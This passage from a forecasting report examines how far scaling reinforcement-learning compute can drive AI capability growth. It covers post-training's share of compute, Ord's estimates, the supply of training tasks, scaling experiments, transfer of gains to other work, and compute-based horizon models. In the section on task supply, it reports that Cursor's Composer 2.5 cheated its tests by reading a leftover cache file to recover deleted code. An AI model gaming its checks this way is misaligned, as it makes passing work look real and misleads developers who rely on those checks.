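The speedup also reached different companies at different times. A November 2026 comment in the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the ECI record by developer. OpenAI's best scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's kept rising at their old rate until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar factor. The commenter suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. The main rival explanation for Anthropic's speedup, that AI agents now help with its research, can't explain OpenAI's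 speedup in 2024. The records of single companies are short and noisy, and they don't show when Anthropic scaled up its reinforcement learning. If the commenter is right, though, the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is a second temporary boost and isn't a reason to expect a third.

This evidence makes it likely that post-training caused much of the speedup, but it doesn't show that the growth in compute was responsible. Developers were also improving their training problems, graders and algorithms, and a fixed computing budget doesn't limit those improvements in the same way.

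### Estimates from the first reasoning models

In May 2025, Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to estimate how much compute reinforcement learning was using. An OpenAI chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition showed o3 using ten times the training compute of o1, which had been released four months earlier. He concluded that the chart counted only reinforcement learning compute, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be unlikely if that were all the compute used to train it.

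The chart gave a ratio but no absolute amount, so he looked at other models with similar scores:

- **DeepSeek-R1** generated about 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) during reinforcement learning. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put this at 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, at a cost of about $1 million. That is around 20% of the compute for pre-training its base model.
- **Llama-Nemotron Ultra**, from Nvidia, used 140,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 10²³ operations. Pre-training the original base model had taken 4 × 10²⁵, so the share was under 1%.
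- **Phi-4-reasoning**, from Microsoft, used less than 0.01%.

The Nvidia and Microsoft models are poor guides to how much compute o1 and o3 needed. Before reinforcement learning, they were trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, which replaced much of the training they would otherwise have needed. R1 is a better comparison, but o1 was probably a bigger model, and OpenAI's methods may have been more or less efficient. The largest training runs exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Josh You concluded that reinforcement learning for o1, and most likely for o3, was still below that scale, though probably not by many factors of ten.

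He expected the gap to close within about a year. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that its reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as its pre-training.

### When reinforcement learning catches up with pre-training

The date of parity depends on the starting share and the two growth rates. If s is reinforcement learning compute divided by pre-training compute, k is the number of months in which reinforcement learning grows tenfold, and g is the yearly multiplier for pre-training, then

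months to parity = log10(1/s) / (1/k − log10(g)/12)

Suppose reinforcement learning compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pre-training compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning then grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a month and pre-training by 0.05, so the gap of two orders of magnitude shrinks by 0.20 a month and closes in ten months. The table shows how many months it takes to reach parity under other assumptions, with pre-training still growing fourfold a year.

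| Starting share | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 5% | 5 | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 17 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 26 | 90 |

At the four-month pace, a tenfold error in the starting share moves the date of parity by only five months. The growth rate of post-training compute matters more, and it is estimated from only two models, o1 and o3. The growth of pre-training compute matters least. If it stopped, parity would come in eight months instead of ten.

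If o1 used as much reinforcement learning compute as R1, then o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6% of a 10²⁶ run. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, reinforcement learning compute would match that run around October 2025. If o3's share was 1% instead, the date would be around February 2026.

A forecaster can turn a parity date into a capability date by assuming that growth drops to the long-run rate at parity. In the running example, time horizons start from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, double every 88.6 days until parity, and then double every 196.5 days:

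| Date of parity | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Mid-February 2026 | April 2028 |
| End of June 2026 | November 2027 |
| End of December 2026 | March 2027 |

Each extra month of fast growth means the target is reached about 37 days sooner. The sudden drop in growth is a simplification, since further scaling gets gradually more expensive as post-training compute approaches parity.

Parity is also only a convenient marker, and the best split between the two stages may be quite different. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning at many points in the pre-training of small language models, using what remained of a fixed budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, starting reinforcement learning earlier didn't make up for a weaker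 base model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best share rises with the budget at first and then falls, and that pre-training always gets the largest part. Both results come from systems far smaller or simpler than commercial ones. If they also hold for commercial systems, developers who pay for their own pre-training would stop increasing the share before parity, and the fast phase would end sooner than the table suggests.

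### Whether the ceiling has arrived

Few developers publish how they divide their training compute. The available figures disagree widely:

| Model or family | Date | Post-training compute compared with pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 20% | Outside estimate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Under 5% at launch | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About equal | Company's chart |
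| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Company's report |
| Qwen models | January 2026 | About 5% | Outside estimate |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | Over 100% | Company's statement |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Five to six times as much | Company's statement |

The Gemini and Qwen estimates are from Kourabi and Patel, who thought Google had increased the share for Gemini 3 but still used little compute for post-training compared with other leading companies. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes its figure of more than 10% as unusually high for a model with public weights, and attributes such models' poor results on hard tasks to too little post-training compute. DeepSeek's post-training compute evidently didn't grow as fast as in Josh You's scenario, which had it increasing tenfold every four months. At that rate, R1's 20% would have grown to more than 50 times pre-training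 compute by December 2025.

The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pre-training. For Composer 2.5, The Decoder reports that 85% of the compute went to further training and reinforcement learning. The ratio in the table assumes that the other 15% went to pre-training its base model, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already released. The 85% includes some further pre-training on code, so the ratio for reinforcement learning alone is lower.

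Cursor's example shows that a developer can go past parity and keep getting better results, but that little room for growth is left afterwards. If a stage takes a fraction f of a fixed training budget, it can grow by a factor of at most 1/f. The limit is 100-fold at 1%, twofold at parity and less than 1.2-fold at 85%. Cursor's next step was therefore to increase the whole budget, and *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute.

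OpenAI and Anthropic matter most for the frontier, and neither has given a comparable figure for the share of its training compute that goes to post-training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more than GPT-4.5 once the company had learned to scale post-training productively.

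Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. A commenter there notes that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

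That much compute would cost little compared with Anthropic's budget. DeepSeek's base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations and cost about $6 million, so 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million at the same price. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, so a 10²⁶ run would be about 2% of that. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the cost could be several times higher, and much of the quarterly spending goes on serving customers. Even so, Anthropic could pay for far more reinforcement learning on a typical model than it has used, whatever the current ratio of reinforcement learning to pre-training compute.

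So some developers have reached the ceiling on post-training's share of training compute, but at least one leading company could afford to spend much more on it. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) says that post-training is still getting more expensive. He compares the resources needed for complete post-training at the frontier with those needed for pre-training in early 2023, when pre-training was moving out of most researchers' reach.

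The expected slowdown hasn't appeared in the ECI, which rose in nearly a straight line from September 2024 to August 2026. Reinforcement learning at the leading companies may still have been growing quickly, or other sources of progress may have taken over. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for Anthropic's low training compute. METR estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A pre-training revival could have made up for slower gains from reinforcement learning. But measured capabilities haven't sped up to match the faster fall in loss, and researchers haven't agreed on what the difference means. Forecasts that ended the fast rate in early 2026 based only on the parity calculation ended it too soon.

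### The supply of tasks

More chips do little for reinforcement learning without suitable tasks to train on. Pre-training could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most reinforcement learning tasks. Each task needs a prompt, a grader and often an environment (the simulated software or website in which the model acts). Barber and Denain, who collected answers from 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell environments, describe building these tasks as a key bottleneck.

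A model learns from a task only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail, because training works by comparing them. Interviewees wanted at least 2% or 3% of attempts to succeed, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Tasks therefore stop being useful as a model improves. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems partway through, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on.

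The quality of RL tasks matters because training on each one uses a lot of compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that a model makes 64 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, and that the developer could otherwise sell those tokens at $15 per million. Each task then uses $480 of compute per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses it five times. They argue that it makes no sense to save money on a task that will use so much compute. They sell such tasks, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Barber and Denain also heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task.

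At $480 a task, a $200 million reinforcement learning run would use about 420,000 different tasks, or fewer if it repeated some. DeepSeek used 85,000 prompts in 1,800 environments for V3.2's agent training. Buying 420,000 tasks would cost between $80 million and $800 million. The largest developers can afford this, especially if they reuse the tasks. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on environments, and projections put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $19 billion in 2026.

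Quality control is harder to buy. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said they could find experts but struggled to manage them and check their work as their numbers grew. Automatic methods also discard much of their raw material. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public software projects and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, a yield of less than 5%.

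Programming offers a way around this, because existing tests can grade artificial tasks. Cursor has an AI agent delete a feature from a working program, then trains Composer to rebuild it until the tests pass. Using methods like this, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The model also learned to cheat, in one case using a leftover cache file to work out what the deleted code had looked like. Such shortcuts waste compute and can teach the wrong behaviour, so graders need more checking as models improve. The supply of tasks is harder to expand in fields without automatic tests. Mathematics problems are easy to make and grade, but according to one founder, training on them doesn't carry over as well to other skills.

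Longer tasks also limit growth. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that model transcripts were getting about five times longer each year. If reinforcement learning compute grows only fourfold a year after parity, and model size stays the same, the number of attempts falls by a fifth each year. During the fast phase, when compute grew a thousandfold a year, the number of attempts could still rise 200-fold a year. The shortage of tasks is therefore most likely to slow growth before parity, and the shortage of compute after it.

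### Experiments before the final run

The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Researchers first test methods at smaller scales, generate data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

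Josh You warned in 2025 that reinforcement learning might not scale as far as the cost of a single run suggests if developers must run many parallel experiments to find out which problems and graders work. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of research compute to final-run compute, a $1 billion final run would be accompanied by about $10 billion of research compute, more than half of the $19 billion projected for 2026.

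The same ratio gives a rough growth rate. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. If the ratio held, final runs would cost about $1.8 billion in 2026, so spending on them would have roughly doubled each year. Cheaper chips would make compute grow faster than spending, but still far slower than tenfold every four months. OpenAI could put more into final runs by cutting back on experiments, but it would risk using the extra compute on less-tested training methods.

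## How much capability more post-training compute buys

Once reinforcement learning (RL) takes a large share of the budget, scaling it up further adds substantially to total spending. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how steeply capability rises with RL compute. The best-known estimate is pessimistic. In October 2025, Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL alone would need about a million times more compute to match the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

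### Ord's estimate, step by step

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord read each axis as a logarithmic scale covering a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line is half as steep, he concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

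That figure is about right if Ord read the axes correctly. Extending the RL line straight gives 4,300-fold, and treating it as the middle of an S-curve, as he does, gives about 11,000-fold. He also used a chart from the launch of o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The same two methods give between 4,500-fold and 7,400-fold for that chart. But both charts come from the same company and cover versions of the same competition.

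Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much RL compute helps about as much as three times as much inference compute. He checked it against two other comparisons. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3. On software repairs and science questions, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison is weak support because OpenAI hasn't published how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord notes only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. Both comparisons also reflect every other improvement between the models.

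There is much less evidence for the millionfold figure. Each GPT generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Ord cites two estimates, one by Jones (2021) and one by Epoch AI, that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match a hundredfold increase in training compute. Jones studied game-playing agents, so that estimate may not apply to language models. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take six tenfold increases instead of three, or a million times more RL compute.

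Because the two ratios multiply in the exponent, small errors in either one change the answer enormously. The table shows how much more RL compute would match a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute:

| | RL needs as many tenfold increases as inference | 1.5 times as many | Twice as many (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference needs as many as pre-training | 100× | 1,000× | 10,000× |
| Inference needs 1.5 times as many (Ord) | 1,000× | 32,000× | 1,000,000× |

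As explained earlier, once RL compute equals pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A millionfold increase is out of reach. Ord gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. For a millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each of those GPUs with five data centres as large as the original and use five years of the world's electricity.

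Ord thought RL compute had grown about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. By his conversion, that growth improved capability by roughly as much as one GPT generation. He expected that another tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning, but that scaling beyond that would no longer be cheap.

### Better models or longer answers

Two and a half weeks earlier, Ord had argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that even these gains came mostly from letting models write more before they answer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. For each benchmark, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths. He credited RL with the gap between the base model's score and that line at the base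 model's answer length, and credited longer reasoning with the rest of the improvement.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg had used the same pair of models and estimated a roughly even split. They compared the base model with the reasoning model's no-thinking mode, but that mode still wrote about twice as much as the base model, so Ord corrected for the difference. His figures rely on a straight line, which can't hold near 0% or 100%, though he found that S-shaped curves gave broadly the same result.

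Most of the second column also depends on RL, since Ord agrees that RL taught the model to make use of reasoning up to 30 times longer. The split is therefore more useful as a guide to cost than as a measure of RL's contribution, because longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive. The essay also covers only the first step from a base model to a reasoning model. Ord says the more important question is how another tenfold increase in RL would change the returns to inference, and that outsiders lack the data to answer it.

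### Falling costs and larger tasks

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. Extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL for tasks a model can already solve with more thinking. But RL also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before, including many of METR's tasks.

Epoch AI's main objection is that high costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At those rates, a thirtyfold increase in cost per answer would disappear in one and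 a half to two years.

A forecast of the best available model depends on costs at launch, which can be high. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that just running the model for OpenAI's breakthrough score on the ARC-AGI benchmark reportedly cost $3,000. If prices also fall for the largest models, the same money buys more reasoning at the frontier each year. Some of the savings won't carry over to those models, because they come from training small models to imitate large ones. Epoch AI says these small models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

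It also called the evidence on RL scaling thin, and suggested that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total cost. Better methods could make the line steeper. In one published comparison (discussed below), a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed, which would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only how much the method can matter.

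In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt objects to counting all growth in an AI's compute use as inference scaling. An AI may use more compute because it is doing a larger task, which would also take a person more work, or because it is spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to costing more than human labour. If a new model handles tasks twice as long for twice the money, its cost relative to human labour stays the same.

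He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this sustainable kind, with exceptions such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had no data for this, and his charts use invented numbers to illustrate the idea. A commenter proposed checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. Suppose the cost per task doubles every three months and the horizon every four. The AI's cost relative to a human's then doubles once a year, so a model that now costs 3% as much as a person would match the person's cost in about five years. If the two grow at the same pace, rising inference costs give no reason to expect the trend to slow.

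### What controlled experiments show

Published charts from AI companies mix many changes together. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, varied one thing at a time, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model try each of these 16 times. They then fitted an S-curve to the average pass rate:

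R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The ScaleRL recipe combines the best existing methods. In a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the earliest part of training, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law, the usual curve for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data. For a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 hours correctly predicted the results up to 45,000. These fitted curves were accurate, but they extrapolated compute by factors of about two and three, while Ord's argument covers factors of thousands.

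The ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute. Khatri and colleagues warn in conference slides on the same work that training for longer cannot fix a method with a low ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones.

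This S-curve is much steeper than the one Ord read from OpenAI's charts. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. In a set of 16,000-hour runs, B was about 2 for ScaleRL, so a fourfold increase was enough. Ord's 10,000-fold increase would require a B of about 0.3. One likely reason for the difference is that Khatri and colleagues trained one model on the same problems repeatedly, until it had learned most of what it could from them. OpenAI's record spans two models and, quite possibly, changes in the problems and methods. If so, compute alone doesn't explain steady progress over several tenfold increases, which depends on replacing the training recipe before its gains level off.

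#### Later studies

Three 2026 studies complicate the case for the S-curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with a log-linear law, under which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics-only version stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the other levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts held up well on mathematics benchmarks but were unreliable for coding and planning. A developer therefore can't yet tell from a good fit whether performance is near a ceiling.

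Meta reported a similar pattern for its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Meta's claim of "smooth, predictable gains" from RL, and Cheng and colleagues describe Meta's results as log-linear. But those results were scores on training tasks, which are weak evidence of performance on new ones.

The longest successful extrapolation comes from video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They compared which agents scored higher on the same game levels and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute raised ratings by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which means the agent with ten times the compute scores higher about 80% of the time. A straight line fitted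 to the ratings predicted performance with up to 100 times more compute. Average game scores were much less predictable.

The choice of measure therefore affects whether returns seem to diminish. A pass rate has to level off by 100%, but Elo ratings and time horizons have no such limit. Zheng and colleagues don't think every environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, the best model size fell over part of the range before rising again, which the overall trend doesn't show. Small agents learning one game also differ greatly from language models that start with extensive pre-training.

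How much a model gains from RL depends on its pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the study of small chess models described earlier, found that the score gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pre-training data. Models with lower pre-training loss also scored higher after the same amount of RL. Both patterns appeared again in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. If both hold at commercial scale, a fixed exchange rate between RL and pre-training, as in Ord's calculation, is too simple, because a developer that improves its base model also gets more from its next round of RL.

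### Whether the gains carry over to tasks without automatic checks

All of these experiments graded answers or game results automatically. A forecaster interested in research, management or other open-ended work also needs to know how far the gains generalize. Ord suspects they will be narrow because a model gets much less information per token from RL than from pre-training (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Late in pre-training, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token. In RL with a pass-or-fail grade, it learns at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may take 10,000 tokens or, on long agentic tasks, more than a million.

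These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be far more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. Low information also can't by itself explain why the RL line is so shallow, because reducing the information per unit of compute by a constant factor shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. Longer attempts could make the line shallower. If the length of attempts grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps.

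Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer directly. They trained several versions of the same 4-billion-parameter base model, each on 5,000 prompts. They trained some versions on mathematics, with an automatic check of the final answer, and others on open-ended chat, with scores from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict human preferences. The table also includes General-Reasoner, which others trained from the same base on 46 times as many checkable questions. The last two columns show an AI judge's comparisons of answers to open-ended requests.

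| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| General-Reasoner | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics clearly improved answers to open-ended requests, and it raised one coding score by 24 points with almost no programming in the training set. But chat training improved open-ended answers much more, and far more checkable data didn't close the gap. Chat training also did nearly as well as mathematics training on mathematics. The reward model and the AI judge may be biased toward some of the same features, which would inflate the chat-trained model's scores, although its lead remained when the judging allowed for length and formatting. Chat requests are also a limited test of open-ended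 ability, because pleasing answers don't show whether a model can choose a good research question, and METR's November results showed weak judgment in much stronger models.

Cheng and colleagues found that gains transferred less predictably to other tasks. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Training also often made a model more likely to succeed on its first try but reduced the number of problems it could solve in 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries. RL can therefore extend what a model can do as well as make it more consistent, but improvement in the training domain is a poor predictor of performance in other domains.

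So forecasters should adjust a growth rate fitted to automatically graded tasks before applying it to other work. Developers can narrow the difference in growth rates by building graders for more kinds of work. Epoch AI thinks much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into extending RL to fields beyond mathematics and coding, each of which offers new early gains that take little compute.

### Three ways to model post-training compute

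A forecaster has to turn this evidence into a growth rate. The simplest approach, adding RL compute to pre-training compute inside effective compute, fails for the recent past. While RL was a small share of training compute, even a tenfold increase barely changed the total, far too little to explain a visible speedup. RL compute needs its own term:

doublings per year = g_L + b × r

Here g_L is the long-run growth rate of time horizons, r is the number of tenfold increases in RL compute per year, and b is the number of doublings each increase adds.

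METR's fits give 1.86 doublings a year for the long-run trend and 4.12 for the recent one. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months, then r, the number of tenfold increases a year, was 3, and b, the number of extra doublings from each tenfold increase, is about 0.75. This estimate is generous because it attributes the whole speedup to RL compute, and none of it to better methods or the slow year of 2023. Once RL compute can grow only as fast as a budget that rises fourfold a year, r drops to 0.6. The three models differ in what happens to b after that.

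If post-training compute is a lasting driver of progress, b stays at 0.75. The log-linear results from games and mathematics training support this, as does the finding that better base models gain more from RL. New fields of training could also replace those that level off. Even so, growth falls to 2.31 doublings a year, a doubling time of 158 days, which is between the long-run and recent rates but much closer to the long-run one. For the recent trend to continue, RL compute would have to keep growing tenfold every four months, or something else would have to make up the difference.

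In **a one-off rise in level**, b drops to zero and growth returns to the long-run trend from a higher starting point. The jump in ECI scores when reasoning models arrived fits this pattern, as does Ord's argument that the cheap increases are nearly over. The ScaleRL ceilings support it only for a developer that keeps the same model, problems and methods, and no leading company does that.

If RL compute has diminishing returns, b shrinks as that compute grows. The most direct evidence for this is the S-curves and the levelling-off that Cheng and colleagues saw in mixed training. Progress would start near the 158-day rate and slow toward the long-run rate. How quickly it would slow is a guess, since nobody has measured a ceiling across successive generations of commercial models.

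The next table applies the three models to the running example, starting from Claude Opus 4.5. It assumes that the fast phase ended in June 2026 and that under diminishing returns b halves with each further tenfold increase.

| Model | Date for 167 hours | Date for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting driver | July 2027 | February 2029 |
| Diminishing returns | August 2027 | May 2029 |
| One-off rise | November 2027 | October 2029 |
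| Recent trend continues, for comparison | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Diminishing returns is the most reasonable default because it matches the experiments on any single recipe, and a slow fade allows for developers continuing to improve their recipes and base models. But the forecast date for month-long (167-hour) tasks depends less on which of the three models is used than on when the fast phase ends. The choice of model moves that date by about three months, while under the one-off model, ending the fast phase in mid-February rather than late December 2026 moves it by 13 months.

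## Linking capability growth to compute and AI-assisted research

A growth rate lasts only as long as whatever drives it keeps growing. Time horizons doubled every seven months while developers' computing power was growing several-fold each year, so anyone who extends that rate for a decade also assumes a decade of similar growth in chips and spending. A forecaster can instead forecast each input and work out the resulting growth in capability. This helps when more is known about an input's future than about the trend's. Compute is the obvious input to start with because companies plan their spending on it years ahead.

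### Horizon growth from compute growth

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker built a model of this kind in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. It starts with effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an efficiency factor A that rises as algorithms improve. The time horizon H depends only on that product:

H = F(A × C)

Suppose H rises as a fixed power of effective compute, with exponent γ. If g stands for a yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale, then

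g_H = γ × (g_A + g_C)

The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use compute E:

g_A = k × E^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, the same experiments produce slower progress. The growth rate of A can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which requires λ × g_E = β × g_A. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at

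g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

At recent rates of compute growth, it gets halfway to a new level within months.

Finally, suppose training and experiments each take a constant share of total research and development compute, R. Then C and E both grow at the same rate as R, and

g_H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

Everything in front of g_R is constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth.

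Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β, about 0.95, from earlier work on OpenAI. These values give a multiplier of about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, horizons grow 3.4-fold a year and double every 6.8 months, very close to the long-run trend.

The basic model leaves out researchers and assumes that only a shortage of compute limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. An appendix adds human labour as a second input. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45%, so adding labour barely changes the forecast as long as the labour is human.

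### The evidence and the 2033 forecast

If γ is constant, horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that come in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained most of the variation within each model family and benchmark (R² = 0.906).

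The line flattened a little at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, so the largest had less data than its size called for. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949, but some flattening remained. The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families. Neither family consists of reasoning models, so the test can't show how horizons respond to reinforcement learning compute.

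The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025, and assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the same rate as before. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at roughly its historical pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the past trend simply continued. For 80% success, the delay is seven years.

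If the flattening in the test is real, each further increase in compute improves capability less, and a slowdown in compute growth delays week-long tasks at 50% success by seven years instead of two. However, the projection may be too low. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. With that much more revenue, the companies can buy more compute than they planned in 2025, provided manufacturers can make enough chips.

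### What a break in 2024 does to the model

The proportional rule depends on both horizons and compute having grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. But Epoch AI found that horizon growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, and that ECI growth sped up even more in April 2024. If compute growth didn't speed up as well, the ratio between the two growth rates changed, and a forecaster has to decide how to interpret the new ratio.

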